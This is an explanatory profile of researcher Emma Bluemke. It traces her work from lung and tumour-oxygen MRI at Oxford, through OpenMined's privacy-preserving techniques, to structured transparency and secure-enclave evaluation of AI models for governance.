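# Emma Bluemke: from medical imaging at Oxford to OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI

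## Who is Emma Bluemke, and what was the Oxford doctorate about?

Emma Bluemke is a researcher who trained in biomedical imaging and later moved into privacy technology and AI governance. Bluemke's first publications, starting in 2015, were on lung imaging and then cancer tissue. Bluemke then did a doctorate in engineering science at the University of Oxford, on measuring oxygen in tumours with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Between August 2019 and November 2020, while a doctoral student, Bluemke published five articles with OpenMined, a non-profit foundation and open-source community, led by Andrew Trask, that builds privacy-enhancing software. Bluemke later spent about two years managing research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit that separated from Oxford University in 2021. In 2024 GovAI reported that Bluemke was leaving to build new programmes at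 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models.

### Research before Oxford

Public sources on Bluemke's career do not mention a first degree. The early papers show what Bluemke worked on and with whom, but an institution listed on a paper is not evidence that Bluemke earned a degree there.

Bluemke was third author and Grace Parraga last author on two conference papers from March 2015. The first, *Automated pulmonary lobar ventilation measurements using volume-matched thoracic CT and MRI* (Guo, Svenningsen and colleagues, 2015), aimed to measure how well each lobe of the lung fills with air. MRI of inhaled helium-3 shows where the gas goes, while CT shows the boundaries between lobes. The team scanned ten people both ways in a single two-hour visit and wrote software that warped the CT image onto the MRI, so the lobe outlines could be laid over the ventilation image. The automated measurements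 did not differ significantly from manual ones, and the two correlated at 0.77.

The other paper concerned the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs and can enlarge in chronic lung disease. Doctors had judged its size by its diameter. In *Three-dimensional segmentation of pulmonary artery volume from thoracic computed tomography imaging*, Lindenmaier, Sheikh and colleagues (2015) measured its volume instead. Three observers each measured the scans of 15 ex-smokers five times. One observer's repeated measurements varied by only 2 to 3 per cent, and the other two observers were not significantly more or less consistent.

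Bluemke next appears with a Toronto group around Alessandra Tata and Arash Zarrine-Afsar that used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by the ratio of their mass to their charge. It can tell living cancer from dead tissue, but a full chemical map of one thin tumour slice took about five hours. Tata, Gribble and colleagues (2015), in *Wide-field tissue polarimetry allows efficient localized mass spectrometry imaging of biological tissues*, proposed taking a quick picture in polarised light and aiming the spectrometer only at the areas that look different. Tata, Woolman and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Detection of Necrosis in Breast Cancer*, used this method to find dead tissue in human breast tumours grown in mice, and cut the time to about two minutes. Bluemke was fifth of ten authors on the first paper and eighth of twelve on the second, which suggests that she contributed to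 the laboratory's work but didn't direct it.

Dead tissue of this kind often results from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Hypoxia became the subject of the doctorate.

### Why a tumour's oxygen matters

A tumour tends to outgrow its blood supply, leaving parts of it too far from a working vessel for oxygen to reach them. This protects the tumour from radiotherapy. Radiation damages DNA partly by creating reactive molecules, and oxygen then reacts with the broken strands, which makes them harder for the cell to repair. Ubert, Kassey and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Oxygen-Enhanced MRI and Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Oximetry* that cells with an oxygen pressure below about 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) need two to three times the radiation dose for the same effect. McCabe, Martin and colleagues (2023) add in *T1 based oxygen-enhanced MRI in tumours* that tumours below this threshold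 also respond worse to chemotherapy and are more likely to spread.

One remedy is to bring oxygen to the tumour. Oxygen nanobubbles are fatty particles about 100 nanometres across, suspended in an acidic liquid that has had oxygen bubbled through it. In earlier experiments, they improved the response of tumours to sonodynamic therapy, in which ultrasound activates a drug. Bluemke co-authored one of those studies. But when researchers measured the oxygen in the tumours directly, they did not always find a significant rise, so although the treatment seemed to work, nobody could say with confidence that it worked by delivering oxygen.

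Bluemke, Young and colleagues (2022) explain in *Determination of oxygen relaxivity in oxygen nanobubbles at 3 and 7 Tesla* that the instruments were part of the problem. A fibre-optic probe has to go into the tumour and samples a single spot, while oxygen varies greatly within a tumour. Photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and sound, compares haemoglobin that carries oxygen with haemoglobin that does not, so it misses oxygen that arrives in a bubble. The field needed a way to quantify oxygen throughout the tumour, without a needle or an operation, that doctors could repeat before, during and after treatment.

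Bluemke's thesis, *Magnetic resonance imaging of oxygen nano-carriers for the treatment of hypoxic tumours*, examines whether MRI scanners already in clinical use can do this. Bluemke wrote it at New College for a DPhil, Oxford's name for the PhD, in the Department of Engineering Science. Two members of that department supervised it, most likely Eleanor Stride and Daniel Bulte, since they co-authored most of the papers from the project. The year of the degree is also uncertain, but the papers that match the thesis chapters came out between 2020 and 2022.

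### From relaxation time to oxygen pressure

The field of an MRI scanner lines up the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water. A radio pulse knocks them out of line, and T1, the longitudinal relaxation time, measures how long they take to realign. Oxygen molecules are weakly magnetic because they have unpaired electrons. Oxygen dissolved in water speeds up the realignment of nearby nuclei, so more dissolved oxygen means a shorter T1.

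Researchers usually work with the rate, R1 = 1/T1, because it rises in a nearly straight line with oxygen pressure:

R1 = R0 + r × P

Here R0 is the rate without oxygen, P is the oxygen pressure in mmHg, and r is the relaxivity, or how much each extra mmHg raises the rate. Bluemke and colleagues measured a relaxivity of 0.00057 per second per mmHg for nanobubble solution in a scanner with a magnetic field of 3 tesla.

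Suppose a liquid has a T1 of 2 seconds, so that R1 is 0.500 per second. Raising the oxygen pressure by 100 mmHg adds 100 × 0.00057 = 0.057 to R1, which brings it to 0.557. T1 falls to 1/0.557, or about 1.80 seconds, and a scanner can detect that change. Dividing the measured change in R1 by the relaxivity gives the change in oxygen pressure.

The calculation gives the change in oxygen, not its level. R0 depends on temperature, acidity, protein content and magnet strength, so a single scan cannot show how much oxygen is there unless someone has calibrated the same material under the same conditions.

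R1 is even harder to interpret in blood. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen is itself magnetic and raises R1, so R1 falls when oxygen binds to it. R1 rises only once the haemoglobin is almost full and further oxygen dissolves in the plasma. A doctor who looked only for a rise in R1 could therefore miss an increase in oxygen.

Much of the thesis develops three mathematical models for these cases, in order of increasing complexity. The first covers simple fluids. *A simplified empirical model to estimate oxygen relaxivity at different magnetic fields* (Bluemke, Stride and Bulte, 2021) collects 28 published values of the relaxivity and fits a formula that predicts it from field strength and temperature. The formula fits well (R² = 0.93) for fields from 0.011 to 8.45 tesla and temperatures from 21 to 40 °C.

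The second model handles blood, by adding up the contributions of red cells and plasma. In simplified notation:

R1 of blood = f × [A + d × (1 − S)] + (1 − f) × [B + r × P]

In this equation, f is the share of the blood's water inside red cells, A is the rate in red cells full of oxygen, B is the rate in plasma without oxygen, and d is the extra rate that fully deoxygenated haemoglobin would cause. S is the saturation, the fraction of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the pressure P increases. As oxygen increases, the first bracket shrinks and the second grows, so the equation reproduces the fall and later rise. Bluemke's third model, in *Modeling the Effect of Hyperoxia on the Spin–Lattice Relaxation Rate R1*, applies this equation to blood inside tissue. It computes the change separately for arterial and venous blood when a patient switches from air to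 extra oxygen.

Bluemke's doctorate was on MRI measurement and physical modelling, not machine learning. Its models are equations with a physical or empirical basis.

The thesis also draws on data from two clinical trials of oxygen-enhanced MRI, in which a patient is scanned while breathing air and again while breathing oxygen. The extra oxygen dissolves in well-oxygenated tissue and shortens T1, but in hypoxic tissue haemoglobin takes up the oxygen first and T1 hardly changes. Bluemke's patient studies covered anal cancer and head and neck cancers. In *Oxygen-enhanced MRI MOLLI T1 mapping during chemoradiotherapy in anal squamous cell carcinoma* (2020), Bluemke, Bulte and colleagues found that breathing oxygen did not significantly change tumour T1 before treatment but significantly shortened it afterwards. They suggested that the difference could reflect a change in blood flow through the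 tumour, which shows that T1 results are hard to attribute to oxygen alone.

### The nanobubble experiments

The group had reason to think that MRI could detect oxygen from bubbles. In *Magnetic resonance imaging of oxygen microbubbles* (2019), a team that included Stride and Bulte put larger bubbles into a gel and saw no effect on T1 while the bubbles were intact. When they burst the bubbles with ultrasound, T1 fell significantly at the higher of two concentrations. In an early conference abstract, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging of Oxygen Carriers in Treatment of Hypoxic Tumours*, Bluemke, Owen and colleagues tested nanobubbles in living tumours and reported a significant drop in T1-weighted signal six to eight minutes after injection. The drop is puzzling because a shorter T1 normally makes such an image brighter. Haemoglobin taking up oxygen might be the cause, but the abstract does not explain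 the result.

For the 2022 paper, Bluemke and colleagues returned to laboratory experiments to determine the relaxivity. They made nanobubble solution from lecithin, citric acid, glycerol and a liquorice-root compound, and bubbled oxygen, nitrogen or air through it for three minutes. For a 7-tesla small-animal scanner, they filled seven small syringes with nanobubble solutions and water at different oxygen levels. For a 3-tesla hospital scanner, they filled twenty glass vials, five each of air nanobubbles, oxygen nanobubbles, plain water and oxygenated water. They mapped T1 in each set, then measured the oxygen pressure with a fibre-optic sensor.

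R1 rose linearly with oxygen in both scanners (R² = 0.97), even with fats and acid in the mixture.

| | 7 tesla (animal scanner) | 3 tesla (hospital scanner) |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxivity, per second per mmHg | 0.00024 | 0.00057 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00016 to 0.00031 | 0.00048 to 0.00065 |
| Smallest detectable rise in oxygen | 103 mmHg | 111 mmHg |

The paper's abstract and conclusion swap the two field strengths, so its results section is the better source for checking these figures. The pairing in the table also agrees with earlier findings that oxygen has a stronger effect on R1 in weaker fields.

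The bottom row comes from a standard formula, 2.2 × SD / r, where SD is the usual scatter of R1 in the tissue. The scatter comes from published tumour scans, because test-tube measurements would have made the method look better than it is in tissue. At 7 tesla, the formula gives 2.2 × 0.011 / 0.000235, or 103 mmHg.

Nanobubbles probably deliver far less than that. Earlier work estimated the rise in a tumour at about 30 mmHg, though the method probably underestimated it. The authors respond that their threshold applies to a single voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, and that averaging over a whole tumour would reveal smaller changes. They also calculate that a study of 10 to 15 people, each scanned before and after, would have 80 to 95 per cent power at 3 tesla, but they do not state the size of change they assumed. The sample sizes fit a change of about one standard deviation, or roughly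 50 mmHg on the paper's numbers, so even a study of this size may not detect the expected rise of 30 mmHg.

Other effects could also be mistaken for oxygen. Nanobubble solution with no added oxygen had a higher R1 than water, and the difference matched the effect of an extra 130 mmHg of oxygen at 3 tesla and 230 mmHg at 7 tesla. The authors expect dilution in the bloodstream to shrink this error, but they tested only one concentration. A temperature drift of half a degree would throw the estimate off by 32 mmHg at 3 tesla, about as much as the whole oxygen increase expected from the treatment. The detection limits also assume that nothing except oxygen changes R1, which the authors say is often unrealistic in the body. The experiment showed that oxygen changes R1 in nanobubble solution, but left open whether a scanner can follow the treatment in a patient.

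Oxygen-enhanced MRI was still a research technique in 2026. When McCabe and colleagues searched the literature in May 2022, they found 49 studies, none of them a large multicentre trial linking the scans to patient outcomes. Work with patients has continued, and *Oxygen-enhanced MRI in patients with uterine cervical carcinoma* describes a significant increase in the tumours' response to oxygen by the third week of chemoradiotherapy. But Ubert and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no imaging method could yet map absolute oxygen levels in tumours well enough for clinical use. They propose to calibrate the scan against tiny oxygen sensors implanted in the tumour, and have published full results for one mouse. To check their scanner, they first measured oxygen's relaxivity in water at 9.4 tesla, and the value fell within the range they had extrapolated from Bluemke's 2021 model.

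## How did medical imaging lead to privacy technology and OpenMined?

A shortage of data in medical imaging led Bluemke to privacy technology. Machine learning was a main topic at the field's largest conferences in 2019. That August, in the OpenMined article *Privacy-Preserving AI in Medical Imaging*, Bluemke asked why AI had advanced so much faster on ordinary photographs than on medical scans.

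Bluemke's explanation was the shortage of training data in medical imaging. ImageNet, a public collection for training image-recognition software, holds over 14 million pictures, while medical imaging datasets typically cover hundreds of subjects. Even the UK Biobank, a large British health study that scans its volunteers, will never include 14 million people. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts pictures in one case and people in the other, and one MRI scan contains many pictures. But additional images of the same person can't substitute for images of more people, and the gap remains very wide.

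Hospitals already have the missing scans. Healthcare centres produce millions of scans every year, but they cannot publish them, and Bluemke did not think they should. Removing patients' names is not enough to protect them, because software can predict age and sex from some scans, and people have identified patients by combining several anonymous datasets. Bluemke's solution was to let researchers train models on a hospital's scans without receiving a copy, so that the hospital would keep control of them.

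Bluemke also expected the data to be more representative. Studies that rely on volunteers often have too many young university students, who are not much like the patients a model is meant to help.

### Three ways to use data without seeing it

The article names three techniques. Federated learning trains one model across several institutions. Each hospital receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own scans and sends back the new parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A central server averages them and sends out the result for another round. Hospitals with more scans usually count for more. Suppose one parameter comes back as 0.2 from a hospital with 100 scans and as 0.6 from a hospital with 300:

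(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5

The shared model's value is 0.5, and no scan has left either hospital. When Bluemke wrote, the University of Pennsylvania was already leading a medical trial of the method with Intel and 19 other institutions. Nvidia and King's College London tested it on brain scans from 285 tumour patients. Their model did slightly worse than one trained on pooled data, according to ITPro's *Nvidia and King's College London join forces to inject privacy*.

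Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The data owner adds random noise to the result, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a particular patient. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

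P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

So adding or removing one patient can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

Suppose a hospital has 40 patients with a rare disease. If it published the exact count, then published 39 after one known patient left, anyone could work out that this patient had the disease. To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published count is wrong by 2 on average. If the hospital publishes 42, that figure is only 1.65 times as likely from a true count of 40 as from 39, so readers learn little about any one patient.

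The protection weakens with each release, because the epsilons add up. Ten such counts could reach a total of ε = 5, which allows a ratio of about 148. As OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* explains, a data owner can therefore give each researcher a privacy budget, which is a maximum total epsilon. If two hospitals hold a patient's records, both hospitals' budgets count toward that patient's exposure.

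Encrypted computation means calculating on data that stays encrypted or split into secret shares. Suppose two hospitals want to know their combined number of cases, but neither will reveal its own. One has 5 cases and splits the number into −1 and 6. The other has 8 and splits it into 10 and −2. Each sends one share to each of two servers:

| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with 5 cases | −1 | 6 | 5 |
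| Hospital with 8 cases | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The servers publish only their totals, 9 and 4, which add up to 13. Real systems draw the shares at random from a very large range, so a single share reveals nothing. The secret is safe only if the servers do not pool their shares. Multiplication is harder than addition because the servers have to exchange messages, so network speed limits how fast they can work. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers, needs less communication but much more computing.

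### Leaks and noise

Federated learning alone does not keep patient data private. A hospital's update records how its scans changed the model, so it can carry traces of those scans. A server operator who follows the rules can still sometimes infer the local data from the updates. *Privacy-Preserving Data Science, Explained*, a May 2020 OpenMined guide that Bluemke co-wrote, raised this problem, which she had not raised in 2019.

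Secret sharing can close that gap by revealing only the combined update to the server. It doesn't stop the finished model from leaking individual records it may have memorised. In the guide's example, someone gets a predictive keyboard to complete the phrase "my social security number is". Differential privacy limits this kind of leak, so a serious system needs a combination of the techniques.

The noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. An average error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it is a fifth of a count of 10. This is a drawback for medical imaging, where small samples were the original problem.

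Stronger privacy may still improve accuracy overall if it persuades more people to take part. OpenMined's *Yes, privacy is worth the effort. Here’s why* (2021) illustrates this with an economic model in which accuracy is highest at a moderate epsilon, because very strong privacy adds too much noise to the data and very weak privacy makes people drop out. The result depends on how much the model assumes people care about privacy, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital deciding whether to join a study.

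Another difficulty is that researchers normally look at their data, and someone who cannot open a scan may not notice that it is mislabelled. In the slides for a 2020 lecture, *Privacy Preserving AI*, OpenMined's leader Andrew Trask listed this as a drawback of working on remote data. His partial answer was to give researchers example data to look at.

### PriMIA: the techniques combined

In May 2021, a team from the Technical University of Munich, Imperial College London and OpenMined published a test of the combined techniques on medical images. *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) presented PriMIA, free software that extends OpenMined's tools. Trask was a co-author of the paper, but Bluemke was not.

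The software learned to sort children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Three computers trained the model together without exchanging images. An earlier version of the work, Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis*, gives these accuracies:

| | 145 test images | 352 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with encrypted averaging | 88% | 89% |
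| Federated learning without encryption | 89% | 90% |
| Training on data gathered in one place | 90% | 91% |
| Each of two radiologists | 79% | not reported |

On the smaller test set, the differences between the three models were not statistically significant, but all three did significantly better than the radiologists. Both radiologists recognised normal images well (96 per cent) but had trouble telling the two kinds of pneumonia apart. One scored 47 per cent on the bacterial cases, and the other scored 41 per cent on the viral ones.

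None of these figures includes differential privacy, which the 2021 version added. According to Physics World's *Diagnostic AI algorithm focuses on privacy protection*, differential privacy significantly lowered the model's performance, to about the level of the radiologists. Models trained on a single hospital's share of the data did far worse than the shared model, which supports Bluemke's argument that imaging research needs data from many places.

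The team also tried to reconstruct patients' X-rays by attacking its own models. It recovered images similar to the originals from the centrally trained model, but nothing usable from federated models with encrypted averaging or differential privacy. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a mathematical guarantee, since somebody may invent a better attack. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee, but it also reduced accuracy the most.

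The training images came from a public collection, and only the test images came from routine clinical work. The study therefore showed that the software worked, but it did not show that hospitals would give the software access to their private archives.

It is hard to establish how many hospitals used such methods in 2025 and 2026. Most published systems are research projects. *A federated learning architecture for secure and private neuroimaging analysis*, for example, describes a system that trains on brain scans from several sites and encrypts the parameters before they leave each site. In 2026 OpenMined was still inviting partners to design federated learning projects with it, and SyftBox, one of its main tools, was still in beta. The technology therefore appears to be experimental rather than standard in hospitals.

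### From hospital scans to control over data

Trask started OpenMined and was leading it by March 2019, while he was a doctoral student at Oxford, according to TWIML AI's *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Data Science with Andrew Trask* (2019). He later became a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to GovAI's *Andrew Trask*. The public sources on Trask and OpenMined do not give a founding date for the community or explain how Bluemke came to join it.

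Trask's reasoning was close to Bluemke's. The 2020 slides contrasted problems that have public datasets, such as recognising objects in ImageNet, with cancer, dementia and depression, for which no comparable public data exists. Trask asked whether researchers could "answer questions using data we cannot see".

OpenMined's main answer was PySyft, a code library that adds privacy techniques to standard machine learning tools. Bluemke recommended it in 2019 because imaging scientists could use it without becoming privacy experts. The four 2020 articles that OpenMined lists under Bluemke's name are about PySyft and the reasons for building it.

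OpenMined's *PyGrid*, from April, describes a network for running PySyft across institutions, summarising a talk by the PyGrid team's leader, Ionésio Lima Da Costa Junior. In the main example, a hospital lists its monthly birth records on the network, labels them and decides who may see the raw values. A researcher finds the records by their labels and receives a pointer to them. The researcher gets an error when trying to copy the data, but can ask the hospital's server to add up the babies' weights, and then divide by the number of babies to get the average.

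In that example, anyone who knows four of the five babies' weights can calculate the fifth from the exact average. A privacy budget would guard against this, but in 2020 the team was still planning to build one. In early, undated instructions for PyGrid, OpenMined told users not to use the code to protect data because it was "very insecure".

The May guide, *Privacy-Preserving Data Science, Explained*, introduces a series of tutorials. Bluemke wrote it with Antonio Lopardo, Trask and Nahua Kang. They summarise each technique in a sentence or two and give its limits. They advise choosing a mix of techniques according to how far the parties trust each other. Colleagues inside one company may need very little protection, while a hospital dealing with a possibly hostile outsider needs a lot. The guide also covers the safety of the model itself, since federated learning gives all participants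 a copy, which they could steal or sabotage.

By September the subject was no longer mainly medicine. OpenMined's *Companies have too much access to our data* describes two problems. Companies collect and keep too much personal information, which thieves can steal and the companies can use to influence people's behaviour. Meanwhile, researchers cannot learn enough from data that might help them treat disease. These problems seem to call for opposite solutions, since publishing more data would worsen the first and locking it all away would worsen the second.

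To address both, the article proposes controlled access to the answers that data can give. A phone app could learn from its users without collecting their records, and a person could prove one fact about their health, signed by a doctor, without handing over the rest. The 2019 article had already argued that a hospital could let others use its scans while keeping control of them, and this one extends the idea to anyone with a phone. It also invites social scientists and philosophers to join the discussion, because the techniques cannot determine who should be allowed to ask which questions.

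In November, OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid* returned to practical tools. Duet is a program that connects a data owner with a data scientist. The scientist sends each request with a reason, and the owner accepts or refuses the request. OpenGrid was to be a public register where owners could describe their datasets without uploading them. OpenMined also planned to add ways for owners to earn money from the use of their data without selling copies, since a company that sells a copy creates a competitor.

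Duet gives the owner control but relies on the owner's judgement. An owner who approves ten harmless-looking totals may not see that together they identify a patient. Owners therefore still need a mathematical limit on what the answers reveal.

### Bluemke's role at OpenMined

OpenMined's author page describes Bluemke as a "PhD student in medical imaging" and gives no position in the organisation. The articles suggest that Bluemke was a writer who explained the technology to people outside the field. Bluemke is not among the main software contributors thanked in the PyGrid article, and Bluemke's Duet article refers readers to a talk by Nick Rose for the technical details.

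There is no good evidence that Bluemke taught in OpenMined's courses. Trask is the only instructor listed for *Secure and Private AI*, the Udacity course she recommended in 2019. OpenMined later created its own free series, whose first class was due to start on 2 January 2021. Neither *Announcing the Private AI Series* nor OpenMined's announcement of the second course mentions her.

OpenMined developed the series with several partners, including GovAI, which was then part of Oxford. Bluemke's work with Trask had also moved beyond explaining software. In December 2020, they published a paper with Ben Garfinkel and others on structured transparency, a general account of who should be able to learn what from data, and for what purpose.

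## What is structured transparency, and how did Bluemke apply it to AI?

Structured transparency means controlling who can learn what, when, and for which use, so that information serves only an agreed purpose. People did this long before computers. In a secret ballot, the public learns the total but not how each person voted. A bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without revealing its contents. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues gave this aim a general framework and argued that new privacy technology could achieve it in many cases where people had assumed they must choose between using data and protecting it.

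Trask and Bluemke are credited as equal contributors to the paper, which they wrote with Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of GovAI and Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons of OpenMined. The five describe it as the result of more than two years of research and conversation around the two organisations. The discussion must have started by 2018, before Bluemke's first OpenMined article, so Bluemke probably joined it partway through. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed the name. Tantum Collins, later a co-author of Bluemke's at GovAI, edited the text closely. Drexler and Collins both became authors of a revised version.

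The definition draws mainly on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this view, people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows in a way that suits the setting. A patient expects a doctor to pass a scan to a specialist, but would object if it reached an employer. Trask and colleagues adopt this view of privacy but do not address its hardest question, which is what flows are right. Communities disagree on the answer, so the paper deals only with how to enforce a flow once somebody has chosen it.

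The same tools can therefore serve bad purposes. A company could train an algorithm on people's online activity without ever seeing the data, then use it to manipulate them. The paper describes the tools as "morally agnostic" for this reason. Drexler has since applied the idea to state surveillance in the essay *Security without Dystopia*, which imagines AI systems that search detailed data inside a sealed environment and report only specific threats, while human investigators can make only a small number of queries. How much privacy people keep depends on who sets that limit, and Drexler suggests splitting the keys so that several parties must agree to any sensitive step.

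### Four problems with sharing

Suppose a research institute wants to know whether a company's AI model would help someone make a dangerous germ. The institute has 200 test questions, which it wants to keep secret because they are hazardous and the company could train the model on them. The company wants to keep the model's weights (its parameters) secret because anyone who copied them could run the model.

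The copy problem is that a sender loses control of information once someone else has a copy. Here it affects both sides, since each would have to hand over something valuable. It also gets worse quickly as more parties take part. The revised paper, by authors from OpenMined and GovAI, counts n(n − 1) sharing relationships among n parties, because each must trust all the others. Five hospitals would have 20 relationships, and 20 hospitals would have 380.

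Information also comes in bundles. A driving licence proves a customer's age to a barman but also reveals an address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. In the example, the institute needs only a score, but it would receive the whole model if it ran the test on its own computers. The edit problem is that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender changed the information before sharing it. The company might supply a version of its model made more cautious for the test. This problem was not among the three named in the 2020 paper, but Bluemke included it in 2023.

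The institute and the company could both give their secrets to an auditor they trust. The auditor would then know more than either of them, and somebody would have to watch the auditor. The authors call this the recursive oversight problem.

They propose letting people get what they need without receiving a copy. They do not expect anyone to solve the copy problem itself, because nothing can make a recipient forget.

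### Five components in one test

The framework divides this task into five components. Input privacy means someone can process information without being able to read it. The institute and the company could each send their material to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The model would answer the questions inside the enclave, so the company would never see the questions and the institute would never see the weights.

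Output privacy limits what people can work out from the result. If the enclave released every answer, the institute might collect enough of them to train an imitation of the model. Instead, the enclave releases one number, say 30 dangerous answers out of 200. Even this total can leak information, like a hospital's exact patient count, because a second run without question 17 would reveal whether the model's answer to it was dangerous. The same remedies apply: adding random noise to the score or limiting the number of runs.

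Input verification shows where information came from. The company can publish a hash of its model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The enclave hashes the model it receives, and the institute checks that the two hashes match. Output verification shows that the enclave did the agreed calculation. The enclave signs a record of the code it ran, so the company cannot substitute a program that always reports zero dangerous answers.

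Flow governance determines who can change these arrangements. If the enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, the institute cannot add a second test on its own, and the company cannot arrange to receive the questions afterwards.

Trask and colleagues compare the five components to sending a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving out sensitive details provides output privacy. The signature and wax seal provide the two kinds of verification, and a locked safe provides flow governance. The comparison works less well for verification, because a letter involves almost no computation and the signature and seal serve nearly the same purpose. In a model test, the two kinds of verification differ because someone could still run the wrong test on the right model.

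Privacy and verification normally conflict because the easiest way to check something is to look at it. A tax auditor, for example, has to read the accounts. The paper's most important technical claim is that cryptography can weaken this conflict by letting an auditor confirm one fact about data without seeing the data.

### Five uses in AI governance

One illustration in the 2020 paper already involved checking an algorithm. Outside auditors would test a bank's credit scoring for unfairness without the bank making its method public. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) extended this thinking to AI models in general. Bluemke was first author, and her co-authors were Collins, Garfinkel and Trask.

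The first use Bluemke and colleagues discuss is external scrutiny, the examination of an AI system by people outside the company that built it. Publishing a model's weights would allow this, but the company could not then stop misuse or take the model back. They recommend working out exactly what each researcher needs, and borrow AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman's distinction between the model itself, information for judging its risks, and information for rebuilding it. Someone studying bias, for example, may need to query a model but not see its training code.

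Structured transparency is close to structured access, Toby Shevlane's proposal that companies let people use or study a model through a controlled interface instead of releasing its weights. Bluemke and colleagues write that such an interface solves the copy and bundling problems, since the company can set rules and withdraw access. But it solves them only for the company, because a researcher who sends questions through an ordinary interface gives the company a copy of them. Structured transparency aims to protect both the company and the researcher.

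The second use is proving that a deployed model is the one that was audited. A public registry would list models and their audits, and a user would receive cryptographic evidence that each prediction came from a listed model. The third is monitoring models in private settings. For example, the owner of a therapy app must check that its model follows quality guidelines without reading anyone's conversations. This use is the least developed of the five, because Bluemke and colleagues do not specify a technique or explain what the owner should do when a conversation the owner cannot see goes badly wrong.

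Shared governance, the fourth use, would give several parties control over one model. Organisations that pooled their data to build it might want a guaranteed share of the profits, or a company might share control with an outside body to prove that it follows a rule. Groups of data owners could also keep their data on their own machines and refuse to contribute unless the developer shares information about accidents. Bluemke and colleagues add that people should be able to report accidents anonymously and still prove where they work. When Microsoft released Bing Chat, users posted many screenshots of its strange behaviour on Twitter, some of them fake.

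The fifth use builds on a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete to oversee companies and governments set the goals. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a network that sends tests from many interest groups to a model, runs them on the model owner's computers and records which ones the model passes. An educational app developer could then check that the exact version of the model had approval for use with children. Companies change their models often, so the network would have to repeat the tests quickly after each change.

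These uses depend on each other. A registry is useless to the app developer if the auditor's software records results in a form that the app cannot check. Bluemke and colleagues argue for open, interoperable standards like those of the internet, which let equipment from different makers work together. Start-ups were already selling audit software in 2023, and the authors feared that one company could own the system that AI oversight depends on. Trask had an interest in this argument because he led an organisation that builds open software for the purpose, but that does not make the argument wrong.

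The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It also carries over a sentence from the 2020 paper with the caveat that the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use of input privacy. Its claims about what the tools "could" do therefore needed practical tests.

### Trials with companies

The earliest trial began with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. The coalition wanted outsiders to be able to study the algorithms that recommend content online. When Bluemke and colleagues wrote, the plan was to use OpenMined's PySyft software to examine systems at Twitter and Microsoft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the 2023 pilot at Dailymotion, a French video platform, and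 mentions similar work with Twitter and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

Dailymotion put data about its videos on a secure server, including titles, tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended each one. It gave the researchers invented data in the same format, which they used to write their code. They proposed to examine whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

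The pilot showed that researchers could get an answer without seeing the data or going through a lengthy legal review. But Dailymotion chose the data and could have refused the question. Beers and Toner list safeguards against a company deleting records as a feature for future systems, so the researchers had to trust that the data was complete. The question also did not directly concern the extremist content that had prompted the coalition.

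When both sides of a test have secrets, they need an enclave that each has reason to trust. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into it. When the enclave starts, the chip uses the key to sign a hash of the software inside. Each side compares that hash with the one it expects and sends its material only if they match. The method fails if the software has a flaw, or if the manufacturer and the owner of the computer conspire.

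In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the test on a joint call took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

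The trial tested the procedure on a tiny scale, with no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The model's design and the test code were also visible. The acknowledgements include Bluemke's name and affiliation, Anthropic, but not what Bluemke contributed.

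### The first test with real secrets

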